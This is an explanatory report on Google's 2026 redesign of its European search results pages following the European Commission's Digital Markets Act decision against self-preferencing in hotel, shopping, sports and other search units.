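# Google's 2026 redesign of European search results under the Digital Markets Act

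## What is the Digital Markets Act, and what does it require of Google Search?

On 8 September 2026 Google changed the look of its search results in Europe to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law on the conduct of the largest digital platforms. *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Google official told Reuters this was the "largest reduction in quality" in the search engine's 29-year history. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind that claim came from Google.

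The redesign followed a decision of 23 July 2026 by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which enforces the DMA. The Commission fined Google €890 million, including €460 million for favouring its own services in search results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the fine concerns Google's app store.

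### Gatekeepers and core platform services

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems and web browsers. The list also includes "online intermediation services", such as marketplaces and app stores, which connect businesses with customers. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if it runs at least one core platform service and meets three conditions. The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, its service is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and its position is entrenched or soon will be.

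Those conditions are vague, so Article 3 of the law sets numerical thresholds for them. The Commission presumes a significant impact if a company offers the same service in at least three member states and had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It presumes that a service is a gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and that the company's position is entrenched if the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three years. A company that meets every threshold must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it.

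Alphabet, Google's parent company, notified the European Commission of nine services on 3 July 2023. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Alphabet as a gatekeeper* (2023) put Alphabet's average market value in 2022 at €1,087 billion, more than fourteen times the Act's threshold. Google Search also clearly qualified. Alphabet reported between 300 and 400 million signed-in monthly users in the EU for 2022, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press account of the July 2026 decision. Alphabet contested only Gmail, arguing that email runs on open standards, so Google doesn't control who reaches whom. The final list of eight services omits Gmail but includes Google Search, Google Maps and Google Shopping. Maps and Shopping are relevant here because parts of them appear inside search results.

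These thresholds do not include market share, though Google's is very high. PPC Land, citing the Commission's guidance on a separate DMA decision of July 2026, puts it above 90% in the EU and says it has been at that level for decades. The same article cites a University of Antwerp analysis, also from July 2026, that found a share of roughly 90%. A hotel or comparison site that loses its place on Google has no other search engine of comparable size to turn to. The word "gateway" refers to this dependence.

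### How the DMA differs from competition law

EU competition law already forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission enforces this rule case by case, after the conduct has taken place. It normally has to define a market, establish that the company dominates it, and show that the conduct harmed competition or could have done so. The company can argue that its conduct was objectively justified or made the service more efficient.

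In the DMA's recitals (the numbered explanations that precede its articles), the European Union's lawmakers justified the new law by arguing that enforcement under this procedure comes late, requires extensive investigation of complex facts, and misses gatekeepers that are not dominant in the legal sense. The DMA therefore fixes a list of duties in advance. Once the Commission has designated a company as a gatekeeper, the duties apply to each listed service, whatever the "actual, potential or presumed effects" of the company's conduct on competition in a given market. The Commission stated in the Alphabet decision that, at the designation stage, it should also discard any justification based on market definition or efficiencies, because neither is relevant to whether a company is a gatekeeper.

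This difference matters to the dispute over search quality. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, points out that a platform may have good reasons for treating its own services differently, such as improving the quality of a search engine. Competition law therefore weighs the good effects against the bad in each case, and Google could clearly raise its complaint that a remedy makes search worse. It is hard to see where that complaint would fit under the DMA. Articles 6(4) and 6(7), on app installation and interoperability, each allow a gatekeeper to take necessary measures to protect the integrity of its system, but the ban on favouring one's own services has no exception of its own. The DMA's general exceptions are narrow. Article 9 allows the Commission, in exceptional circumstances, to suspend a duty that would endanger the economic viability of the gatekeeper's EU business, and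 Article 10 allows exemptions on grounds of public health and public security.

Quality can still influence how a gatekeeper complies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (April 2026), a review of the law's first two years of application, says there can be ways to comply "while preserving a good user experience". However, this statement gives Google no defence if it fails to find such a way.

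### The Google Shopping case

The ban grew out of a long competition case about product searches. On 27 June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own comparison-shopping service prominently at the top of the results while its ranking algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. In the meantime, Google had let rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping unit, the row of products above the ordinary links. Höppner (2024), in *Self-Preferencing in Online Search under Article 6(5) DMA*, argues that the remedies under competition law failed, that calls for structural measures grew as a result, and that the DMA's ban was the political compromise. He has a stake in the dispute, since he represented complainants in the Shopping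 case and the book began as a legal opinion for idealo, a price-comparison site. But his claim that the drafters of Article 6(5) had general search engines in mind is easy to accept, because the recitals describe the Shopping problem almost exactly. The DMA's ban is also much wider than the 2017 decision, which dealt only with shopping, because it covers every field in which Google offers its own service on the results page.

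### What Articles 6(5) and 8(1) say

Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from treating its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". Crawling is the automated reading of web pages, and indexing is storing and cataloguing what the crawler finds. The article also requires the gatekeeper to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

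The DMA defines ranking more broadly than the order of links on a page. For a search engine, ranking means the relevance it gives to results as it presents, organises or communicates them, by whatever technical means. "Search results" means any information in any format that the engine returns in response to a query, including pictures, direct answers, paid results, and products or services embedded among the ordinary links. A map with hotel prices on it is therefore a search result, and its size and position are a matter of ranking.

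Much of the later dispute is about the harder question of whether that map is also a *service*. The ban applies if the map is a service of its own that happens to sit on the results page, but not if it is simply one of the ways a search engine answers queries, because Google then has no separate service to favour. When Alphabet notified Google Search, it said this was a question of compliance, to be settled later, but the European Commission partly settled it at once. The Commission relied on recital 51, which describes groups of specialised results that "certain end users" regard or use as distinct from the search engine, and found that results from Alphabet's intermediation services remain part of those services even when they appear inside Google Search. So by September 2023 Google knew how the Commission read the law on this point, though the Commission had not said in the designation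 which units broke it.

Article 8(1) requires a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance, with measures that are effective in achieving the objectives of the law and of the particular duty. Google must therefore be able to show that its changes to the results page achieve those objectives. The Commission still has to find a breach before it can impose a fine.

Article 8 also allows the Commission to specify the measures a gatekeeper must take. It did so on 16 July 2026 for Google's separate duty to share search data with rival search engines. For self-preferencing, it chose instead to investigate a possible breach, and its staff insisted during the investigation that Alphabet was responsible for proposing a solution. Google therefore designed the layout that Europeans now see, although it did so in response to a Commission order.

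### One hotel search, three sets of interests

Suppose someone in Vienna types "hotel in Lisbon" into Google. Three kinds of business want the click that follows.

Before the redesign, Google's results page could include a lodging unit, a block with an interactive map and a list of up to four places to stay. Users could set dates and the number of guests and filter by features such as a central location without leaving the page. According to PPC Land, which cites the text of the July 2026 decision, Google filled the unit with data from crawling, its own observations, licensed data, user contributions, and information supplied by hotels and by comparison sites that compete with Google.

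Those competitors are vertical search services, sites that search or compare offers in a single field. The best known for hotels are Booking.com and Expedia. Both do much the same job as Google's lodging unit, and they depend on Google for visitors whom the unit can intercept. In the consultation for the Commission's 2026 review, many vertical search services said it was enforcing Article 6(5) too slowly and too leniently. They accused Alphabet of delaying compliance by making the results page more complicated. Some of these services are large companies, and Booking.com is itself a gatekeeper under the DMA.

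The hotel in Lisbon is a direct supplier, as are airlines, railways and restaurants in their own fields. It would like the traveller to book on its own website, because it usually pays a commission on bookings made through an intermediary. Google's unit could help the hotel, since it displayed individual hotels by name and could show their prices. If Google shrinks that unit and gives the space to comparison sites, the hotel may lose visibility even though nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. Rail, airline and hospitality associations raised this fear on the day of the July 2026 decision. In CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), they called the finding an important milestone and warned that Alphabet's solutions could "structurally favour online intermediaries" over direct offers.

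The wording of Article 6(5) gives the comparison sites the stronger claim. Its first sentence compares Google's service with *similar* services, and a hotel comparison site is more similar to Google's hotel comparison unit than a single hotel is. Direct suppliers have to rely on the second sentence, which requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions, or on Article 6(12), which requires fair general conditions of access to search engines for all business users. Höppner argues that direct suppliers gain from a ban on self-preferencing, and that a gatekeeper has an incentive to set them against the rival intermediaries. The suppliers' associations plainly disagree about where their interest lies, at least regarding Alphabet's solutions. The Commission's staff said that a solution would have to consider both groups, which is hard to do in a layout for a phone screen.

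### From designation to preliminary findings

The Commission designated Alphabet a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023. Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply, and the duties took effect for Google Search on 7 March 2024.

On that day Alphabet filed its first compliance report. It had removed some links to its own services, such as Maps and Flights, from the results page and added features for other companies' services. The European Commission's *Commission decision opening a proceeding pursuant to Article 20(1)* (2024) lists the main additions. Comparison sites got a dedicated unit with links to their websites, and they could opt in to a richer format for their ordinary results if they gave Google data. New tabs let users filter the page to see, for example, only comparison sites or only airlines. Clicking an item in one of Google's units could open a preview page that listed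 comparison services with prices and reviews.

The Commission was not persuaded that these measures were sufficient. On 25 March 2024, eighteen days after the duties began, it opened an investigation into whether they ended the favourable ranking of Google's own vertical search services. It also examined whether some of the measures might undermine compliance, which the DMA's anti-circumvention rule in Article 13 forbids. In its second annual report, of 6 March 2025, Alphabet still maintained that the 2024 measures were sufficient.

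On 19 March 2025 the Commission sent Alphabet its preliminary findings, which are formal objections that a company can answer before any decision. It provisionally found that Google Search treated Alphabet's own shopping, hotel booking, transport and sports results more favourably than rival services. According to PPC Land, the findings also described the range of possible remedies. Google could remove from the page whatever went beyond the functions of a search engine, or give similar services from other companies the same prominence as its own. Alphabet inspected the Commission's file and replied in writing, and sixteen months passed before the Commission adopted its final decision.

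## Why did the Commission find that Google broke the law?

The European Commission adopted its final decision on 23 July 2026. It released the full 153-page text on 3 September, according to *EU publishes text of Google sanction under self-preferencing rules* (2026), a notice from the regulatory news service MLex. Google's redesign followed five days later.

Google and the Commission disagreed about whether units such as the hotel map were part of the search engine or separate services. They largely agreed about what was on the results page.

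The European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search "treats more favourably in ranking" several of Alphabet's other services than similar services from third parties. The Commission's reasoning is largely new. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, notes that this appears to be the first published decision to apply the DMA's ban on self-preferencing, so the Commission had no earlier decision of its own to follow.

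### The three-part test and the nine services

Article 6(5) does not define "similar" services or explain how to tell one service from another. PPC Land, which goes through the decision recital by recital, reports that the Commission split the ban into three conditions in recital 26:

1. Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from Google Search or additional to it, and Google ranks that service among the search results, embeds it in them or displays it beside them.
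2. Other companies offer similar services, which Google Search also ranks.
3. Alphabet treats its own service more favourably than theirs.

A breach requires all three conditions. The Commission found that they held for nine services, which it listed in recital 92 by the type of query that brings them up.

For "transactional" queries, where the user wants to buy or book something, the services are:

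- products, meaning both the row of paid product ads and a separate unit of free listings
- flights
- trains
- lodging
- local places, such as restaurants
- Google Maps

For "content" queries, where the user wants information or a tool, they are:

- translation
- sports information
- games

The Commission's opening summary lists eight items because it combines local places and Google Maps. Recital 92 counts Maps separately because Maps has been a designated gatekeeper service in its own right since 2023. The list does not include AI Overviews, AI Mode or financial results. The Commission had included financial results in its preliminary findings of March 2025, according to *European Commission sends preliminary findings to Alphabet*, an article from SCL, a British society for technology law.

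### What makes a unit a separate service

Most of the argument was about the first condition. The Commission started from the legal definition of an online search engine, which the DMA takes from a 2019 EU regulation. Under that definition, a search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in which they can find information related to their request. The Commission reasoned that a unit with a different purpose is a separate service, even if it sits in the middle of the results page. It gave two independent arguments for this.

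The Commission judged whether a unit was a separate service partly by what users could do in it. For transactional queries, it considered a unit separate when users could filter, interact with and compare competing offers by commercial criteria on the results page itself, with the aim of starting a transaction. For content queries, it considered a unit separate when users could do things in it that were unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase.

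The other way is to examine where the content comes from. If Google assembles a unit from sources it selected in advance, the unit does not come from a search of all websites, so it falls outside the definition regardless of its functions. The Commission applied this reasoning to the sports panel, which Google fills mostly with data licensed from a specific group of companies. Sites such as Kicker.de, lequipe.fr and flashscore.es also offer sports information, but Google crawls, indexes and ranks them in the ordinary way.

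The row of product ads is a more complicated example of a pre-selected pool. Only comparison-shopping services can bid for places in it, and Google's own service, Google Shopping, bids in the same auctions. A shop that wants to advertise there has to give its stock list to one of these services and pay it, and the service decides which of the shop's offers to bid on. The Commission concluded that the row itself functions as a comparison-shopping service, with inventory from advertising partners who meet Google's eligibility rules.

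This auction was Google's remedy in the Shopping case. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that most ads in the unit link directly to a shop, with the label "Shop now", and only an insignificant fraction link to a comparison site, with the label "Compare offers". A third type of ad promotes a comparison site as a whole, but users see it only after clicking a "Comparison Sites" button above the unit. So rivals could take part in the auction, but mostly by supplying other companies' product offers to a unit that Google ran, rather than by promoting their own comparison services.

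The test based on sources has stranger consequences than the Commission's test of functions. If Google displayed two identical tables of football scores, one compiled by crawling the web and the other from a licensed feed, the first would seem to be a search result and the second a separate service, though no user could tell them apart. The Commission's test avoids this problem because it depends on what users can see and use.

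### The hotel unit

The search for "hotel in Lisbon" shows how the three conditions work together. Google's lodging unit contained a short list of hotels, a map that users could drag and zoom, a calendar, a guest selector and filters. A hotel's prices appeared if the hotel had sent Google a data feed or entered them in its Google business profile.

These controls satisfy the first condition because they let a traveller narrow down the hotels by date and location, compare their prices and choose one before visiting any other website, as people do on Booking.com. These functions are a firmer basis for the finding than the test of sources, which would give a less clear answer because Google filled the unit with both crawled and supplied data.

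The second condition is that other companies offer similar services. Alphabet argued that a service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative to Google's. Competition lawyers call this substitutability and use it to decide which companies compete in the same market. The Commission rejected the argument because the DMA's drafters deliberately avoided concepts of market definition. Under recital 11, the law's objective is "complementary to, but different from" protecting competition on a given market. The Commission therefore compared services by the tasks they perform and the functions they offer. By this standard, two services can be similar even if they are not identical and users do not switch between them.

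The choice of standard probably makes little difference for hotels, because Booking.com would very likely pass either one. It makes more difference to the Commission's workload, because under Alphabet's standard the Commission would have had to study how users behave in each of the nine fields.

The third condition concerns prominence. Recital 52 of the DMA extends ranking to "all forms of relative prominence". The Commission looked at how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures or a featured unit, and what users can do with it. Comparison sites could use the tab and the richer result format that Google had added in 2024, but only after they qualified as vertical search services and got onto an internal Google list.

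The page also had no links to rival hotel sites' own interactive maps. Google had removed some links to Maps in 2024, but the preview pages for individual places still had buttons for directions and addresses, and those for some restaurants had a "Reserve a table" button. All of these buttons opened Google Maps. The Commission decided that the March 2024 additions did not make up for the prominence of Google's own units.

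The Commission ruled out, as a general solution, letting rivals gain prominence by sending Google their data and appearing inside its units. If Google requires rivals to become its business partners to get equal prominence, without justification, it is treating them unequally and turning them into suppliers of its own service.

### The solitaire game

A user who searched for "play solitaire" got an interactive box with a play button, and an arrow that opened a menu of Google's other games and tools. The Commission spent several pages on this box. Google's own programmers write the games, rather than taking them from other websites or a data feed.

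The game is a separate service under either test, because playing cards is unrelated to searching the internet and the content does not come from a search of websites. The second condition also holds, because other companies run sites with browser games, which Google Search ranks. Google's version was more prominent because users could start it on the results page but had to follow a link to play anyone else's.

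Free solitaire is a minor market, and a competition authority would be unlikely to open a case about it. The decision covers it because the test has no minimum size. Once a unit meets the three conditions, the Commission does not consider how much money is at stake or whether a rival has lost players. The finding also suggests that Google cannot avoid the ban by building a product from scratch, since it built its solitaire game that way.

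### Alphabet's defence

Alphabet argued mainly from the European Union's definition of search results, which is broad and covers information in any format. It believed lawmakers had made the definition broad on purpose, and concluded that the hotel map was simply part of a search engine's output.

The Commission agreed that search results can take any format, but not that the format determines a unit's purpose. The rest of the definition supports the Commission because it also covers services embedded among the ordinary results, so the same unit can be both a search result and a service. Alphabet's argument establishes that the hotel map is a search result, but the Commission's case also depends on this, because the ban applies to how Google ranks results.

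Alphabet also disputed the meaning of "in principle, all websites", arguing that the phrase sets a minimum requirement for being a search engine and does not restrict what the engine may return. It said that no search engine shows results from every website, because each selects the type of site that fits the query. Alphabet added that crawling can miss pages, return outdated information and struggle with data that is not text, so search engines also rely on licences, data feeds and direct uploads.

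The Commission answered with its test of sources, under which a unit counts as search output only if Google obtained the content by searching websites at large. A pool of chosen partners does not qualify. Alphabet has a reasonable case on this point, because the definition describes a search engine as a whole and its wording does not clearly require the Commission to apply it to each unit separately. A licensed feed may also be the best source for a live football score. The Commission left some room by objecting to a panel that draws *predominantly* on licensed data, but this makes the boundary a matter of degree.

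Alphabet also argued that search engines and intermediation services overlap. Because a search engine also brings users and suppliers together and helps them do business, it said, a result can still be search output even if a booking site might produce something similar. The Commission decided that a result goes beyond search when it lets users filter and compare offers on the page with a view to a transaction. A link to a hotel's website helps a traveller book, but it doesn't provide the filtering and comparison that the calendar, price list and map provide together.

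The remaining dispute over the first condition was about evidence. Alphabet, citing Section D(2)(b) of the DMA's annex, argued that a service is separate only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed empirical evidence of what users expect and do. The Commission replied that it assesses purpose objectively, from a unit's functions and the tasks it performs, and does not need surveys of what users think they are doing.

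The law's text does not fully support either position. The annex sets out how to count users when designating gatekeepers, so it is an awkward source for a rule about self-preferencing. But recital 51 does concern users, since it refers to "certain end users". That wording sets a low bar, because "certain" users need not be most users, and a calendar with a guest selector is fair evidence of how at least some people use the unit. The sports panel is a harder case, because a fan who looks up a score may not know that Google licensed it and may well regard the panel as an ordinary answer.

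Alphabet also objected to the procedure. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the DMA, Google (2025) complained that only its lawyers could see the investigation file, in a data room under restrictive conditions, so evidence in its favour might be missed. The Commission said in its decision that Alphabet's advisers had received non-confidential versions of every document used to support the preliminary findings, and had used the data room from 24 March to 8 April 2025. The Commission withheld its correspondence with the British competition authority and the US Department of Justice.

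### Why the Commission did not have to prove harm

Alphabet objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to vertical search services, suppliers or users. The Commission did not respond with such evidence and held that it did not need any.

The Commission relied on recital 11 of the DMA to find a breach, because the recital makes the law's duties apply regardless of any effects on competition. To set the fine, it relied on Article 30(4), which requires it to consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach and does not mention effects. According to PPC Land, the Commission concluded in recital 680 of its decision that it did not have to investigate impact or harm when assessing gravity. It added that lower prominence can itself count as a disadvantage for companies that would otherwise have been more visible.

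The Commission has a lower burden of proof under the DMA, according to *Google fined*, a commentary by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, because it has to prove only that a gatekeeper failed to comply with the law. In the Shopping case, by contrast, the Court of Justice accepted self-preferencing as an abuse of dominance only if it restricts competition on the merits, as Kirkwood (2026) notes in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*. Article 6(5) contains no such condition.

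The Commission did not have to prove that Google's original conduct did damage, but Article 8(1) requires Google to demonstrate that its compliance measures work. Google can therefore fail to comply by not proving that a remedy works.

Google had objected to this arrangement in its 2025 submission, arguing that the DMA has no express proportionality safeguard against the side effects of intervention. Its main example was the self-preferencing ban. Google said the changes it had already made under Article 6(5) had worsened search for users and reduced traffic to European businesses, and that the Commission was not giving these effects enough weight. Article 8(7) provides a partial safeguard by requiring measures to be proportionate when the Commission specifies them itself, but it did not apply here because the Commission had not specified any.

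The Commission's position on harm looks legally strong because recital 11 is very explicit, but that position limits what the decision can be used to prove. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who signed the decision, said in the Commission's announcement that Google "harms businesses offering similar services" by denying them the same prominence. In that sentence, the harm is the lower prominence itself. The Commission did not establish how many visitors or bookings Google's rivals lost, or whether travellers paid more. Nor did it establish that users would prefer a different page.

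### A fine of 0.13% of turnover

The DMA caps the fine for a first offence at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Alphabet's turnover in 2025 was $402.8 billion, which the Commission converted to about €356.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €35.6 billion. The Commission imposed a fine of €460 million, about 0.13% of turnover and 1.3% of the maximum. On the same day, it fined Google a further €430 million over its app-store rules.

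PPC Land reports that the Commission considered the breach serious because it extended across the whole EU and affected many businesses and users. The breach had lasted about 28 months, from 7 March 2024 to the date of the decision, which the Commission classed as a medium duration. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and one mitigating circumstance, which was that this was among the first non-compliance decisions under the DMA.

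Alphabet argued that it should not be fined. It cited older competition cases, including *Clearstream*, *Motorola* and *Organic Peroxides*, as evidence that the Commission does not fine companies when the legal question is new. The Commission replied that novelty had been only one of several factors in those cases. In *Clearstream* the conduct had already stopped, and in *Motorola* national courts had disagreed about the law. The fine in *Organic Peroxides* was low because the company had played a minor role in helping a cartel.

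The Commission also found that Alphabet had been at least negligent, and that it "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the law. The Commission cited the wording of Article 6(5) and recitals 51 and 52, and its repeated exchanges with the company, including ten meetings between April 2024 and July 2025. It also cited a June 2024 submission in which Alphabet suggested that it could address the concerns by removing designs that people saw as benefiting a separate Alphabet service.

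Google gives a different account of this history. In its 2025 submission, it said that it had sent the Commission more than 40 proposals on Article 6(5) alone, and that "considerable uncertainty" remained about what would comply. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Google could have known that its hotel unit was a problem without knowing which replacement the Commission would accept. The finding of negligence seems well founded for hotels, given what the Commission had written in 2023 about intermediation services in search results. It is less obvious that Google should have foreseen the reasoning about licensed sports data.

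The €460 million fine is modest compared with others. It is less than a fifth of the 2017 Shopping fine, which covered one service instead of nine. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, as ComplexDiscovery recounts. Johannes Reck, the head of the travel-booking company GetYourGuide, told the press that "a fine alone" would not change Google's behaviour, and called for recurring fines that would make compliance the better option. His company has an interest in the outcome, but a one-off payment of this size is indeed unlikely to influence how Alphabet designs its most important product. The order to end the breach matters more, particularly since Google risks daily penalties if it does not comply within 60 days.

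### Two ways to comply

According to PPC Land, the Commission let Alphabet choose how to comply (recital 713), within the range described in its preliminary findings, from equal prominence for similar services to no special prominence for Google's own. Whichever Google chooses, it must add measures to prevent a recurrence, and it may not replace the old conduct with anything that has an equivalent object or effect.

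For solitaire, Google could let other game sites offer a playable box on the same terms as its own, or it could delete the box and leave users with links.

Hotels are harder because equal prominence would mean letting Booking.com, Trivago and their competitors present offers with the same visual features and interactive tools as Google does, on a page with room for only a few such units. Google would need a fair way to choose among them. Given what the Commission decided about compulsory partnerships, it could not simply reserve the places for companies that agree to supply data to its own hotel unit. Google could instead remove the calendar, filters and price comparison, leaving only something a search engine would return. This would be easier to build and check, but users would lose tools that many of them presumably found convenient.

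The Commission objected to where the sports panel and the product ads get their content, so removing functions might not be enough. A plainer panel with the same licensed data might still be a separate service. Google would probably have to change the sources, give similar services equal prominence or stop giving the panel a special place.

Google's freedom to choose how to comply also complicates the argument about who is responsible for the quality of the new page. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to the decision by saying that regulation should improve products, "not make them worse", Kirkwood reports. The Commission required an end to unequal treatment, but Google decided how much of the old page to remove and how much to open to its rivals. Still, neither option would have left the page as it was, and the Commission did not have to consider whether users would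 like the result.

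## What changed on the results page?

Google has redesigned its European results page twice because of the DMA, first in early 2024 and again on 8 September 2026. A traveller in Vienna searching for "hotel in Lisbon" would have seen three quite different pages in under three years.

### The page before 2024

The oldest of these pages remained in use outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The DMA applies throughout the EEA. Franck and Hartl (2025) compared the old page with its replacement in *Coping with Undesirable Effects of DMA Implementation*. Both work at the University of Mannheim, and neither Google nor its rivals funded the study. On 4 December 2024 they searched for a hotel in Hamburg for a night in January. They then repeated the search using a virtual private network to make their computer appear to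 be in each of 20 EEA countries, Britain, the United States and India. The British page matched the one Europeans had seen before the DMA.

The page began with a row of paid hotel boxes, for which hotels and booking sites could bid, followed by text advertisements. Google's hotel unit came next, with a map that had a price on each marker, a short list of hotels and a bar of filters. Clicking anywhere on the unit took the user to Google Hotels, the company's own accommodation comparison site. The ordinary links, including those to Booking.com or a hotel's own website, came last.

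### The first redesign

In January 2024 Google announced, in *An update on our preparations for the DMA*, that it would remove some features from the results page, including its Google Flights unit. New filters for comparison sites would appear as shortcut buttons at the top of the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search To Show More Third-Party Comparison Websites In Europe* (2024). Hotel searches changed on 19 January 2024, according to Mirai, a hotel services company cited by Franck and Hartl.

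Our traveller saw the same advertisements as before. Below them, Google added a row of boxes called "Places Sites", each linking to a booking or comparison site. The boxes were free, and Alphabet said it chose the sites by the same criteria as its ordinary results.

The map and the list of hotels came next and looked almost the same as before, but they no longer led to Google Hotels. Clicking a hotel opened a preview panel with photographs, the hotel's phone number, a link to its website and several links to Google Maps. The panel also had two lists of prices, one of paid offers and one of unpaid offers. Booking sites and hotels had to register with Google to appear in the unpaid list.

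Further down, some ordinary links now had a row of hotel pictures, sometimes with prices or ratings. Google (2024) offered this format to comparison sites and direct suppliers. The format relies on structured data, labels in a web page's code that mark text as a name, price or rating.

Flight searches changed more visibly, because Google removed its own flight unit from the page. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search DMA Rich Results, Aggregator Units & Refinement Chips*, the replacements included "Airline options", which listed airlines on the route with indicative prices collected from them, and "Flight sites", which listed the top-ranked comparison sites. Google created similar units for jobs and products, and first tested the products unit in Germany, France, Czechia and the UK.

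Google's count of "more than 20 modifications" comes from *An update on our compliance with the DMA* (Bethell, 2024). Oliver Bethell, a legal director at Google, published it in November 2024 to cover the previous year, so it does not show how many changes were in place when the duties took effect in March 2024. The count also combines additions, such as the units for comparison sites, with removals, such as flight information and some functions of clickable maps. It is a poor measure of how much the page changed for any one search, because Google could make several of these modifications to a hotel search and still keep its map, filters and prices.

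Users in Europe could also see different results pages at the same time. Franck and Hartl found that the row of paid hotel boxes was sometimes missing. In Germany and Belgium, they saw only text advertisements and plain links because Google was running a short hotel test there. When companies complained about such variation at a compliance workshop, Alphabet replied that it was always developing the page and could not guarantee a fixed layout. A screenshot therefore shows only what one person saw at one moment, and this also applies to the September 2026 screenshots discussed below.

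### Why the first redesign was not enough

The Commission found that, in hotel searches, rivals' new boxes and links did not make up for the tools in Google's own unit. PPC Land reports that the page also had a separate "Lodging" tab, which narrowed the results to individual hotels and rentals.

The gap was wider for products. A comparison service could qualify for an enhanced box among the ordinary results. A user who clicked an item in Google's product unit got a preview page with the item's availability, price, ratings, shipping costs and return policy, and could go on to offers from more shops. Comparison services could appear among the offers on that page only if they sent Google a data feed. Google also had a "Products" tab at the top of the results page, while no individual rival had its own tab.

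The Commission's comparison is persuasive for hotels. Google had removed a route to its comparison site, Google Hotels, but people could still use the search results to do much of what they had done there.

Franck and Hartl had reached a similar conclusion about hotels a year before the decision. They considered the map unit and parts of the preview panel unlawful, but the advertisements and illustrated links lawful. They thought the "Places Sites" row might be close to unlawful but saw no clear evidence of a breach.

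### Proposals and trials, 2024 to 2026

Alphabet did not change these measures for more than two years. In its third compliance report, filed on 6 March 2026, the company confirmed that it had made no further changes, according to PPC Land. During that time, however, Google proposed several new layouts to the Commission and to the companies that appear in its results.

Bethell described one proposed change in November 2024. Users searching for hotels, flights, restaurants or products would get "expanded and equally formatted units", and could choose between results leading to comparison sites and results leading directly to suppliers. Both groups could show more information, such as prices and pictures, and comparison sites would get new advertising units. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land, a trade publication, that the aim was "to find a better balance between these sites".

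The next version to become public, "Option B", followed the preliminary findings of March 2025. According to PYMNTS, a business news site citing a Reuters report on an internal document, it revised a proposal Google had made a week earlier. It had one box for vertical search services and, below it, another with free links to hotels, airlines and transport companies. Google was due to present it at a workshop in Brussels on 7 and 8 July 2025.

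In its September 2025 response to the Commission's consultation, Google wrote that it had made "over 40 submissions on potential compliance solutions". PPC Land later reported this as more than 40 solutions, but several submissions can concern the same layout, for example if one presents it and the next revises a detail, so the number of distinct designs may be much smaller. Google also reported more than 300 meetings with industry and over 1,000 answers to questions. These figures are evidence of a long negotiation, but they do not establish that the Commission rejected 40 different designs.

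In February 2026, a person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Google was about to test a new layout, according to Republic World's *Google Reportedly Tests Changes to Search Results Ahead of EU Fine* (2026). Google would show both its own results and vertical search services, with the top-ranked services displayed by default. Hotels, airlines, restaurants and transport companies would appear above or below them, with real-time data from feeds. Google would start with searches for lodging and add flights and other services later. According to the same report, Google had not implemented any of its earlier proposals, after rivals complained that they did not go far enough.

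Google's 2026 plan seems to have changed what users see by default. In 2024, a booking site got a box with a link, or pictures attached to its ordinary result. Under the new plan, Google would automatically open a rival's own list of hotels in a prominent unit. Barry Schwartz of the trade site Search Engine Roundtable doubted that any of this was new. His article *Google To Test Showing Vertical Search Services In EU* (2026) correctly pointed out that Google had been showing comparison sites in special formats for about two years.

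By the July decision, Google had begun testing changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results. The European Commission called these "substantial progress towards compliance" when it announced the fine. Google was also testing changes to shopping advertisements and to content such as sports, and the Commission was still assessing those changes.

### The layout of 8 September 2026

Google introduced the new layout 47 days after the decision. Reuters reporter Foo Yun Chee describes it in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. One specialised search engine appears at the top of the page, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a sideways-scrolling carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants, without features such as real-time prices. Google's algorithm decides the order.

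Google explained how the page works in instructions it published for website owners the same day. The upper part is the "aggregator unit". Google uses "aggregator" to mean a vertical search service, such as a booking site, comparison site or directory.

If Booking.com ranks first for "hotel in Lisbon", a traveller in Vienna sees its list of Lisbon hotels, with photographs, prices or star ratings. The unit also names other providers, whose lists are closed. If the traveller selects Expedia, its list replaces the first, because Google allows only one open list at a time. Clicking on a hotel leads to the website of the company that supplied the list. This is probably the arrangement Foo describes as one service in detail and two in less detail.

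To appear in the unit, a booking site needs Google's approval as a vertical search service and must meet quality standards. Ranking well is not enough. For hotels, it must also send Google two data feeds, one with hotel names and locations and one with real-time prices. Google promises to use the first feed only for that company's list, not to improve Google's services or a competitor's unit. The promise matters because the Commission had objected to an arrangement in which rivals became suppliers of Google's service. Under the new arrangement, rivals still have to supply data, but the list carries their brand and sends visitors to their site.

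The lower part of the layout is the "supplier unit", for businesses that sell their own services. The hotel in Lisbon does not have to apply or send any data, because Google can fill the unit by crawling the hotel's website. A data feed may still improve the hotel's entry. According to Google, the supplier unit appears only if the aggregator unit, which shows a booking site's list, also appears.

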